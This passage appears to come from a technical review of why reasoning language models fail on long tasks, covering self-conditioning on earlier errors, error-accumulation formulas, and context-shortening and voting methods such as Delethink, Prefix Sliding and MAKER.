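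Another possibility is that the model judges the task infeasible. If so, it should write that the task is too long, overestimate the tokens required, and try harder when the answer is short. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two predictions on the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. Other language models searched the reasoning for claims that the task was too long to complete. Such claims accounted for 73.4 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 10.7 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5.1 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Models that made these claims overestimated their token use by about 24 per cent, while the others underestimated it by 19 per cent. However, the models gave these estimates only after each attempt, so the estimates may not reflect what they expected at the start.

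This explanation fits some models' refusals better than it fits a general fall in effort. Among wrong answers, those that contained such claims were longer than those without them. Among correct answers, they were 54 per cent longer. Igbinedion and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b on correct solutions without these claims. With seven disks, the rate of such claims fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent. The retrained model sometimes wrote up to 38,000 tokens and still failed. The evidence also goes against the third prediction, since in Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' test with short answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's effort still fell on larger puzzles.

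A model might still give up on a problem with a short answer because it can't find a method. In one HorizonMath trace, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "I'm going to fail" and submitted a guess. The problem asked for a formula, so the length of the answer wasn't the obstacle.

If long context suppresses reasoning, a model should write less about the same problem when it has more text to read. Rodionov and colleagues confirmed this with added text, but did not test whether a model's own reasoning has the same effect. Even if it does, that wouldn't easily explain the pattern in the original puzzles, whose prompts were short at every size. If a model became more likely to stop as its reasoning grew, this should limit the length of all long traces, not make traces for ten disks shorter than those for seven.

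Researchers could separate these explanations by predicting reasoning length from the model's internal activity before it starts writing, for puzzles on either side of the collapse. If the predicted length already drops for the larger puzzles, the growing record of reasoning can't be the cause.

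## Do recorded errors cause more errors?

Recorded errors often do cause more errors. Models that answer without thinking first make more mistakes when earlier mistakes are in the context, even at steps that don't depend on those mistakes. Thinking removed this effect on a simple adding task, but reasoning models still do worse on a problem after reading a wrong attempt at it. Two recent papers argue that errors must overwhelm any long enough chain of reasoning, but their proofs largely assume the instability they predict and don't cover a model that can correct itself.

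### How small error rates add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and never corrects a mistake, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes at least 1,023 moves, so a model that gets 99.9 per cent of its moves right would solve it about 36 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent it would succeed 90 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent almost never. The success rate can therefore collapse on long problems even if the model's accuracy per step stays the same throughout.

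Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A gain of 0.9 percentage points in single-step accuracy therefore makes the longest task it can manage ten times as long.

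Now suppose, for illustration, that accuracy is 99.9 per cent for the first 200 moves and 99 per cent after that. The chance of a perfect solution drops from 36 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. A model with a constant accuracy of 99.2 per cent would do about as badly, so researchers can't tell from the share of solved puzzles whether accuracy fell along the way and have to score each step instead.

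### Planting mistakes in the history

Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs no planning. They argue that the models in "The Illusion of Thinking" knew the method but failed to carry it out, so the researchers gave the model the plan and the facts. The prompt listed 100 five-letter words, each with a value from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and reported the new running total without showing any working. If the first word is "alarm" (88) and the second is "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and then 57.

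All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models could look up values or add numbers almost perfectly when doing only one of these, but they had trouble when they also had to keep a running total.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying a wrong total forward does not by itself lower accuracy on later turns. For example, a model that wrongly reports 58 after "coach" and then adds −64 gets credit for answering −6.

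To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of wrong ones. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which they attribute to the longer context. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they planted more errors. Because the histories had the same number of turns, this further loss comes from the wrong answers in the history (self-conditioning) and not from its length.

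Larger models handled length better, but not the planted errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text treats a run of wrong answers as a pattern to follow, and that larger models are better at picking up patterns.

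Part of the loss could come from ambiguity in the task. The prompt asked for the sum of all the turns, so after a wrong total a model might reasonably try to compute the correct one. The scoring accepted only an update of the wrong total. This probably explains little, because a model that answers directly can hardly re-add 100 values.

Self-conditioning also can't cause a model's first mistake, because there are no earlier errors for the model to copy. In the Tower of Hanoi tests, where one illegal move made the whole answer wrong, it could only have affected the result through mistakes in the reasoning before the answer. It does more harm in tasks where a model could otherwise recover from a mistake.

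### What thinking and a shorter history change

When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models think before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or that deleting the thinking from earlier turns may have helped. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so they presumably added up the values again. If so, they avoided the errors by ignoring their earlier answers, which a model can't do when it needs an earlier result it can't recompute.

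Gemma 3 models continued to self-condition even when their history included written working for each turn. Telling them to check their previous total helped early on, but the checks filled the context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors during this check.

Another test used a sliding window, which showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns. The smaller the window, the longer the model stayed accurate. This task suits a window unusually well, since the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. A smaller window also shortens the context and hides past errors at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding the errors. Comparing a short window with an equally short one whose answers researchers had corrected would separate the two effects.

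Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents and judged that 20 to 48 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating earlier mistakes until it failed. But there was no comparison run with the first mistake removed, so the agents may have repeated errors simply because they didn't know what else to do.

### Reading a wrong attempt at the same problem

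The good result for thinking doesn't carry over to harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and then asked for a new solution. They used problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 competition problems from 2025, with 16 attempts at each.

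| Model | No earlier attempt | One wrong attempt | Two wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Nemotron 32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The two commercial models lost little accuracy, and they lost none on some other problem sets. The added text also made the prompt longer, which can lower accuracy by itself. But adding correct attempts generally raised accuracy, so the content must matter, although a correct attempt also reveals the answer.

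Telling the model that the attempt was wrong didn't restore the lost accuracy. Cheng and colleagues looked for a reason in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one into another. After reading a wrong attempt, models wrote solutions that were closer to it than their from-scratch solutions were, even when the prompt warned them against copying. When the model itself had recognised the error, the Nemotron models matched or exceeded their normal accuracy, but gpt-oss-20b still did much worse than normal.

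Other models wrote these attempts. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested how easily advice changes a model's answer with and without the model's own reasoning in context. A short note naming the right option corrected 80.2 per cent of one set of wrong answers when the model had no earlier turn in its context, but 23.3 per cent when its own reasoning was there. In related tests with correct answers, much of this resistance to advice remained when the earlier text wasn't the model's own.

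Models also tend to repeat mistakes they have seen. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that over 75 per cent of the wrong options seven open models chose on hard science questions matched an error already in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that agents using small models become more likely to repeat a command after seeing it fail, and each further failure in the record strengthens the effect. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared ways of fixing failed programs. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 6.1 points higher when it started again without its old program than when it reflected on what went wrong. At 7 billion parameters the two methods tied, but reflection used 2.5 times as many tokens.

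Within a single reasoning trace, much of the damage may come from early errors carrying forward. *FoE* (2026) traces later errors to the earlier wrong values or assumptions they reuse. Correcting the original error greatly reduced new errors, but correcting a later one usually didn't prevent them.

### When the record of an error helps

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) show why deleting errors from the context to limit their harm can go wrong. They paused each agent partway through a planning task, just after it had saved a wrong value. They then edited the history, left the wrong value in place, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured the share of the next few entries that were correct.

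A note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised this share to 66 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for an equally long note with no useful content. Rewriting the history to show the agent saving the right value lowered the share from 50 to 44 per cent. Both edits contained the right value, but the second made it look as if the agent had already finished the job. The edits also differed in who seemed to be speaking and where the text appeared, so this false impression may not explain the whole difference.

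A record of mistakes may also include examples of how to fix them. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type and 47.5 per cent of those of a different type. The agents may have learned from the earlier recovery, or some types of error may be easier to fix. These agents often recovered from later errors, whereas pⁿ assumes that one mistake ends the task.

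### An error curve for long tasks

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain failures on long repetitive tasks without appealing to self-conditioning. They suppose that attention gives irrelevant tokens slightly too much weight, and that the resulting errors add up over the context. The model picks the token nearest to its final vector, so a small total error doesn't change which token it picks, but an error past a threshold makes it pick a wrong one.

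They assume that the largest error in an answer follows a normal distribution in each of q directions, and that its typical size grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The probability that it stays below the threshold is then

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r measures the noise, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. With q = 2, this simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this curve with two others, all set to give 50 per cent at 100 steps. In the middle column, the risk of an error at each step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken.

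| Steps | Constant error rate | Rising error rate | Accumulated error, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 84% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 6% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | Almost 0% | 4% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy is nearly perfect on short tasks and then drops sharply on longer ones, much like the collapse in the puzzle experiments. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they kept the number of disks at ten and asked for only the first c moves. They also shuffled the disk labels, so a memorised solution wouldn't work, and gave the models a rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the formula's curve fitted the results for all three models. A larger puzzle or the difficulty of finding a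 method can't explain the drop, because the puzzle stayed the same size and the models already had the rule.

The formula also fitted list reversal, multiplication and several other tasks, while assuming a constant error rate per token gave a poor fit. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was switching methods as the numbers got longer. When they made the model follow one method, the formula worked.

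This is good evidence that many small errors can produce a sudden collapse without any sudden loss of reasoning ability. It is weaker evidence that the errors come from attention, because the researchers measured only whether answers were right and fitted r and q separately for each model and task. They also tested a version that treats errors at different positions as independent, so that the typical error grows with the square root of c instead of with c. It fitted equally well on average, and they preferred the other version because its values of q were easier to interpret. A suitably rising error rate could also produce a plateau followed by a drop, whatever caused the rise.

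An experiment that changes the supposed cause gives stronger evidence than a formula that fits the data. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, which labels each digit with its place. Its accuracy rose above that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. They would expect this if the labels help the model attend to the right digit, though the prompt also changed the calculation method.

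### Must long reasoning become unstable?

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, argue that small deviations grow until reasoning fails. They write δₜ for the difference between the model's state at step t and the state it would have in perfect reasoning, and approximate its growth as

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I + Jₜ)δₜ + ξₜ

Here I carries the old deviation forward, Jₜ describes how the deviation alters the next update, and ξₜ is fresh random noise. If each step multiplies deviations by ρ and adds noise with variance σ², the total variance builds up as in Zou and colleagues' formula for latent thoughts. It reaches a tolerance Ψ after

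N\* = ln(1 + Ψ(ρ² − 1)/σ²) / (2 ln ρ)

steps. With ρ = 1.1 and a tolerance of 100 times the noise variance, that happens after about 16 steps. Making the tolerance ten times larger adds only 12 more. With ρ = 0.9, the variance levels off far below either tolerance.

The conclusion therefore depends on ρ being greater than 1, which the paper assumes. Its appendix also derives only an upper limit on the deviation. If that limit reaches Ψ at step N\*, reasoning stays within tolerance for at least N\* steps, but it need not fail afterwards. Li, Wu and colleagues even allowed for periods of shrinking deviations when they calibrated a monitoring system based on this theory.

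Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, starts from a different assumption. The model's state has limited precision, every step adds noise, and reasoning follows a single path with no backtracking and no outside signal that could remove the uncertainty. Liao then assumes that each step makes states leading to right and wrong conclusions harder to tell apart, by at least a fixed factor η below 1. The model's advantage over guessing after L steps is then at most

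ρ(L) ≤ ρ₀ηᴸ

where ρ₀ is its initial advantage. With η = 0.99, a full initial advantage falls to a tenth after about 230 steps.

The exponential decay follows immediately from the assumption about η, which Liao says the paper doesn't derive. The assumption is also hard to apply to appending. If the state includes the whole context, the question and every earlier line remain after each step, so the state can't lose information about the right conclusion. A model may use that information less well as the context grows, but a proof would then have to address how attention causes the loss. The argument fits a fixed-size state that gets overwritten better.

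Liao's experiments with language models don't fill this gap. In a text-based navigation game, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 4B explored more when the system periodically reset the search and removed repeated moves. But the system reused the model's stored response whenever the agent returned to the same room with the same options. An agent could therefore loop through the same rooms without any noise building up in its reasoning.

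The assumptions of both arguments fail when a model corrects itself. A model that checks a result and returns to an earlier line no longer follows a single path, and a failed program test gives it outside information. Writing thoughts in words also removes errors too small to change which token is chosen. Raju and Netrapalli count this as an advantage of text over latent thoughts.

Even rare corrections can make a large difference. Suppose a model goes wrong on 0.1 per cent of steps but has a 1 per cent chance at each later step of noticing and fully repairing the damage. After 1,023 steps, it would be on track 91 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent without repairs. Over a longer task, the figure would stay at 91 per cent instead of falling towards zero. This only works if mistakes are reversible and the chance of repair doesn't fall as the record fills with errors. Self-conditioning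 could still do damage by lowering that chance.

Attempts at self-correction can also go wrong. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models get stuck in loops when reasoning through tasks such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi. Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking on looped in 4.7 per cent of its attempts, and a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 62 per cent. Just before a model began repeating whole statements, it had often written that it was stuck and would try again. Its sentences repeated in meaning before they repeated word for word. Most of its attention went to the start of the context and the most recent text, so once the recent text was repetitive, that attention helped keep the loop going.

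## Does it help to keep the context short?

Keeping the context short often helps, although much of the benefit is less computation. Several systems delete most of a model's earlier reasoning as it works, and the model usually does about as well as it does with the full context, or better. Accuracy improves most in small models that would otherwise lose track of their progress, repeat themselves or stop too early. Deleting earlier reasoning does harm when a later step needs the deleted information.

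### How each method decides what to keep

The simplest rule is to keep the latest text. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Delethink, which lets a model reason for 8,000 tokens, then clears its context and restarts it with the question and the last 4,000 tokens of its reasoning. Delethink also keeps the first 100 tokens of the first chunk, which may contain a plan. The model writes another 4,000 tokens before the next reset. Because this rule selects text by position rather than content, the model has to put anything it will need near the end of each chunk. Reinforcement learning can teach it to do so, because a chunk that passes on too little information makes a correct final answer less likely, and only correct answers earn a reward.

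*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops old reasoning one token at a time. The model always sees the whole prompt and a window of recent tokens, such as the latest 4,096, and each new token replaces the oldest one in the window. The prompt has to stay because a model that sees only the window soon loses access to the problem it is solving.

Prefix Sliding can also keep a little information from deleted text, because the model computed the cached keys and values of recent tokens while it could still read that text. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an estimate that this extends the model's reach to about one and a half windows. Delethink clears the cache and reprocesses the text it carries over, so the model keeps only the information written in that text.

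A summary can keep a fact however early it appeared, but the summariser has to judge which facts matter. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (November 2026) trains a separate model to do this. In its method, TruSuCo (truncate, summarise, continue), the reasoning model works in windows of 4,096 tokens. At the end of each window, the system replaces the text with a summary of at most 512 tokens, followed by the window's last 128 tokens word for word. Earlier summaries stay in the context, up to a total of eight on some tasks.

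The training uses no correct answers. For each question, the researchers had the reasoning model continue eight times from its full first window. They then checked how probable the same continuations were when the model saw only a candidate summary and the last 128 tokens. For each token y of a continuation, they computed

Δ = log P(y | summary and last tokens) − log P(y | full reasoning)

A negative Δ means the summary left out something that helped to predict y. Most words depend only on the last few lines, so a plain average of Δ would favour copying the end of the text. The researchers therefore gave more weight to tokens that the full reasoning predicted better than a copied ending did. If the next line needs the 8 from the recruitment problem and the ending doesn't contain it, the token "8" gets a high weight. But each continuation is at most 1,024 tokens long, so a fact the model needs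 much later has little effect on the training.

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) divide the work among several contexts. When the model writes a call, the system pauses the current context and opens a new one with only a subtask. When the model finishes the subtask and writes a return, the system deletes the working and adds only the answer to the paused context. A subtask can call further subtasks. To move 20 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the model calls a subtask to move 19 disks to the middle peg, moves the largest disk, and calls another subtask to move the 19 on top of it. If the system records the moves elsewhere, each context needs only those three steps, and at most 20 contexts are open at once.

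Yang and colleagues prove that recursion lets a model run computations with exponentially many steps relative to the size of the active context. Ordinary chain of thought would need an exponentially long context for the same problems. They also prove that no method confined to a single sequence can do more than summarisation, which can solve any problem whose working memory fits in the context. Recursion can go further because it also uses paused contexts as memory. These hold most of the record outside the model's view, and their total size can be very large.

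The proof may require an exponential number of nested calls, and a model that doesn't store earlier answers may solve the same subtask repeatedly. Recursion also doesn't help a model find a fact in a long document, since some call still has to read the document. In experiments, recursive models were better at searching the possible games of Go on a 4 × 4 board than models that reasoned in a single context, but they had learned from examples that an exact solver had already divided into subtasks.

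### The cost of one long trace

Since each token can attend to all the earlier ones, one attention head makes about n²/2 comparisons between queries and keys in a trace of n tokens. A trace of 96,000 tokens therefore takes about 4,608 million comparisons. Splitting it into twelve separate chunks of 8,000 tokens takes about 32 million per chunk, or 384 million in total, which is a twelfth as many.

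Delethink needs 23 chunks to reach a total of 96,000 tokens, not twelve, because it carries text over between chunks. After the first chunk, each 8,000-token context contains only 4,000 new tokens.

| Arrangement | Chunks | Comparisons per head |
|---|---|---|
| One trace of 96,000 tokens | 1 | 4,608 million |
| Chunks of 8,000, nothing carried over | 12 | 384 million |
| Chunks of 8,000, with 4,000 carried over each time | 23 | 736 million |

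Carrying text over reduces the saving in attention computation from a factor of 12 to about 6. It also adds work outside attention, where each token takes the same amount of computation regardless of context length. In this example, Delethink processes 88,000 tokens a second time, which nearly doubles the computation outside attention. Delethink can therefore be slower than ordinary reasoning for traces below about 32,000 tokens. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training at an average of 96,000 tokens would take 27 months on one H100 chip with the full context and 7 months with Delethink.

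A long KV cache also takes up memory, which limits how many problems a chip can work on at once. On 128,000-token traces, Muennighoff and colleagues generated 448 tokens per second with full attention and 5,224 with a 4,096-token window.

### Does the reasoning get better?

These savings are worth having even without a gain in accuracy, and in many of the tests accuracy stayed roughly the same. Muennighoff and colleagues applied Prefix Sliding to Qwen3 1.7B without further training. The table shows the model's accuracy on AIME 2025, a US school mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of science questions.

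| Recent tokens in view | AIME accuracy | Tokens written per AIME problem | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 27.7 | 47,643 | 35.9 |
| 4,096 | 33.9 | 29,943 | 37.0 |
| 8,192 | 35.8 | 19,373 | 38.0 |
| 16,384 | 35.3 | 19,872 | 38.2 |
| All | 34.2 | 19,158 | 37.6 |

With a window of 8,192 tokens, accuracy on AIME was 1.6 points higher than with the full context. If the older reasoning were hurting accuracy much, removing it should have helped more. With a window of 4,096 tokens, the model did about as well but wrote 56 per cent more, perhaps because it had to work out some results again. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the method's advantage to speed, which lets the model write more in the same time, rather than to better reasoning per token.

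Larger models gave a similar result when Aghajohari and colleagues ran them in Delethink chunks without training. In chunks of 16,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b almost matched its usual accuracy, and Qwen3 30B matched or exceeded its own. In chunks of 8,000, both were less accurate than usual. When the researchers took each model's most common answer to each of the hardest GPQA questions, gpt-oss-120b solved 161 with Delethink and 159 with the full context, while Qwen3 solved 138 either way.

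Training with resets produced a clearer advantage. Aghajohari and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason for up to 24,000 tokens, one with Delethink and one with the full context. The Delethink copy scored higher on three sets of competition problems and matched or slightly beat the full-context copy on science questions and programming. When they let both copies reason longer than in training, the full-context copy stopped improving at around 24,000 tokens, while the Delethink copy kept improving up to 128,000.

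Part of this advantage may come from longer thinking. A model that reasons in short chunks can't see how much it has written, and Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that it therefore ends its reasoning less often. This fits Rodionov and colleagues' finding that irrelevant text makes models stop sooner. The full-context copy may also have learned to finish within its training limit, which would produce a plateau even if a long context did no harm.

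*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (the TruSuCo paper) provides stronger evidence of harm. It gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a prompt with 64 independent multiplications, such as 730 × 74, to solve in order. In the full-context runs, the model's earlier working accumulated in the context. In the other runs, the system cut the reasoning every 2,048 tokens and carried over at most 256 tokens.

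| What the model keeps of its reasoning | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| The first 100 and last 156 tokens | 70.7% |
| An untrained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| A trained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| A rule-written progress note and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

When the model could see everything, its accuracy on the last few problems was below 5 per cent. It sometimes never reached them, and unanswered problems counted as wrong, but this explains only part of the drop. In a related run with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the model reached problems 57 to 63 about half the time, and 7 per cent of its answers to them were right. By then, its context contained about 11,000 tokens.

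The prompt was the same in every run and the later problems weren't harder, so the accumulated record must have caused most of this decline. It's less certain that the record's length was the reason. The record consisted of dozens of similar calculations, which may have competed for attention as the contradictory statements did in Liu's lookup test. The model also had to keep track of which problem came next. Losing its place was probably part of the difficulty, because the progress note, which listed the finished problems and the current one, worked better than any other method.

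The same paper compared several methods on harder tasks with Qwen3 4B, which could write up to 32,000 tokens in each case. In Zebra puzzles, the model matches people with their belongings from a list of clues. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto marked squares. Futoshiki is a number grid with "greater than" signs. Reasoning Cache, an earlier method, has the model make complete attempts of up to 16,000 tokens and passes a note of up to 2,048 tokens from each attempt to the next.

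| Task | Full context | Delethink | Reasoning Cache | Untrained summaries | Trained summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 61.1 |
| BeyondAIME | 31.8 | 34.9 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 36.6 |
| Zebra | 48.1 | 52.2 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 54.6 |
| Sokoban | 37.5 | 35.7 | 39.9 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| Futoshiki | 45.2 | 45.9 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 46.1 |

Every method of shortening the context beat keeping the full context on both sets of mathematics problems and the Zebra puzzles. The trained summaries beat it on all five tasks, although their gain on Futoshiki was no larger than its standard error. On AIME, they scored 10.3 points higher than the full context when the model could write 128,000 tokens. At that limit, the untrained summaries had caught up with the trained ones on mathematics, so the training seems to have mattered less there than the shortening.

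Much of the gain came from runs that would otherwise have stalled. With the full context, Qwen3 4B often fell into loops of repeated text on mathematics problems. Deleting older text almost eliminated these loops, even when the system kept only a copy of the latest tokens. On the puzzles, the model often wrote that it was giving up and then started repeating itself. Prefix Sliding improved accuracy so little partly because a run that is already going well has less to gain from a shorter context. Gemma 3 12B also stayed accurate for longer in Sinha and colleagues' adding task when it saw only its latest turns.

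### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) cut the context to a single step. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and every move was correct. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write a long chain of thought before it answers.

The MAKER system used a separate request for each move. Each request contained only the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next request. The Tower of Hanoi suits this method well because anyone who knows the position and the last move can continue correctly. With an even number of disks, a player can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along (from the third peg, it goes back to the first) and making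 the only legal move that doesn't involve it.

The system collected several replies for each move and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues calculate the odds for the worst case, in which all the wrong replies agree with one another. If each reply is right with probability p and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

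1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table uses p = 0.999, which is roughly GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy when its replies are short.

| Lead required | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote makes a wrong move about a thousand times less likely, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per move. Voting works this well because each step is small. If a single reply contained 10,000 moves at the same error rate per move, only about one reply in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and two replies would rarely agree.

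The calculation also assumes that errors in different replies are independent. To make shared errors less likely, MAKER discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair it. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that models tend to write longer replies when they go wrong, and that replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time. Such replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two replies were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

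MAKER combined short contexts with voting and discarding, so its success doesn't show how much the short contexts contributed. Meyerson and colleagues also found that when GPT-4.1 mini and other models saw only the current position, their error rate per move stayed about the same regardless of the number of disks. Larger puzzles therefore don't seem to make individual moves harder. This suggests that the models in "The Illusion of Thinking" failed because of something else that grows with the puzzle, such as the amount of earlier reasoning in their context.

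The result leaves planning largely untested. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to measure execution separately from what they call insights. Language models often suggest the same strategy when asked, so finding it isn't the hard part here. But the researchers also decided what counted as a step and what information each step needed. In a new problem, a model would have to work out both for itself and might discover halfway through that an earlier choice was wrong. The researchers report promising early results from a version that divides large multiplications into subtasks by itself.

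### When steps are too isolated

Pushkin and Abbé found in Checker Jumping that voting can't correct a move the model usually gets wrong. If replies are right 40 per cent of the time and the wrong ones agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of accepting the right move to 23 per cent. They call the result a no-recovery bottleneck. Once the system accepts a wrong position, every later step starts from it, and the model has no history to check that position against.

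Most of these errors came from writing down the new position, not from choosing the move. On two of its hardest moves, o4-mini usually dropped a red checker from a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent such slips, but they didn't test this.

A few moves of context could also prevent errors. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when its reply began with that move, 74 per cent of the time when it began one move earlier, and every time when it began two or three moves earlier. The position was the same in each case, so the preceding moves must have helped.

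LEAD, a method that predicts eight moves ahead and takes a vote, makes use of this. The model first predicts only the next move, several times, and looks further ahead only if those answers disagree. The system rejects any prediction that contradicts a move it has already accepted. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle and what it cost.

| Method | 11 checkers of each colour | 12 of each colour | Tokens per attempt with 12 |
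|---|---|---|---|
| One move per request | 14% | 0% | 384,000 |
| The same, with voting | 76% | 16% | 1.3 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 5.6 million |

Token use rises steeply for larger puzzles. GPT-5.2 used about 43.5 million tokens per attempt on the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves to solve.

Pushkin and Abbé also compared single-move requests with plain restarts, in which the model makes as many moves as it wants and then continues from the latest position in a fresh context. Single-move requests usually did better, and they conclude that separating the steps matters more than limiting the length of the context. But the comparison doesn't fully separate the two factors, because working on several moves in one reply also lengthens the context. GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the larger Checker Jumping puzzles, where restarts let it begin from an easy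 position and make some correct moves before reaching the hard ones.

### What a short record leaves out

Information can also be lost because it is old. On Sokoban, Qwen3 4B usually worked out early how to number the squares and where the boxes had to go. The text Delethink carried forward often lacked these facts when the model needed them, and accuracy was lower than with the full context. Prefix Sliding had a similar problem on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The model would begin a function, reason in comments for thousands of tokens, and then continue the code after the start of the function had left the window. Prefix Sliding needed a window of at least 16,384 tokens to match full attention.

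Summaries avoid this failure but can omit or distort facts from any part of the reasoning. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, summaries of Futoshiki reasoning kept a third of the items that a program extracted from the original before training, and 57 per cent after it. On mathematics, about 30 per cent of the items in the summaries were missing from the original reasoning or conflicted with it before training, compared with 7 per cent after. A shorter context can also lower accuracy. On AIME, a summariser trained only to stay within its length limit wrote very short summaries, and accuracy was 48.1 per cent, compared with 59.3 per cent for one trained in the usual way.

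A compact record can also make a mistake harder to correct. Reasoning Cache sometimes recorded the false conclusion that a Futoshiki puzzle had no solution, and later attempts repeated it. The model might have found the faulty step in a later attempt if the record had included the full reasoning, but it contained only the conclusion. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, accuracy on Futoshiki would have been higher if the system had stopped at the model's first complete answer.

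Some tasks have no compact state to carry forward. Aghajohari and colleagues tested this limit with crosswords, because the solver has to remember the whole grid and every word found so far. With Delethink, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 30B did about as well as with the full context on 7 × 7 crosswords, but worse on 14 × 14 crosswords. Training might teach them to record the grid more compactly, but it can't help when the state they need is larger than the space available. A latent state of fixed size has the same limit. A long proof can pose a similar problem if nobody knows in advance which earlier results will be needed.

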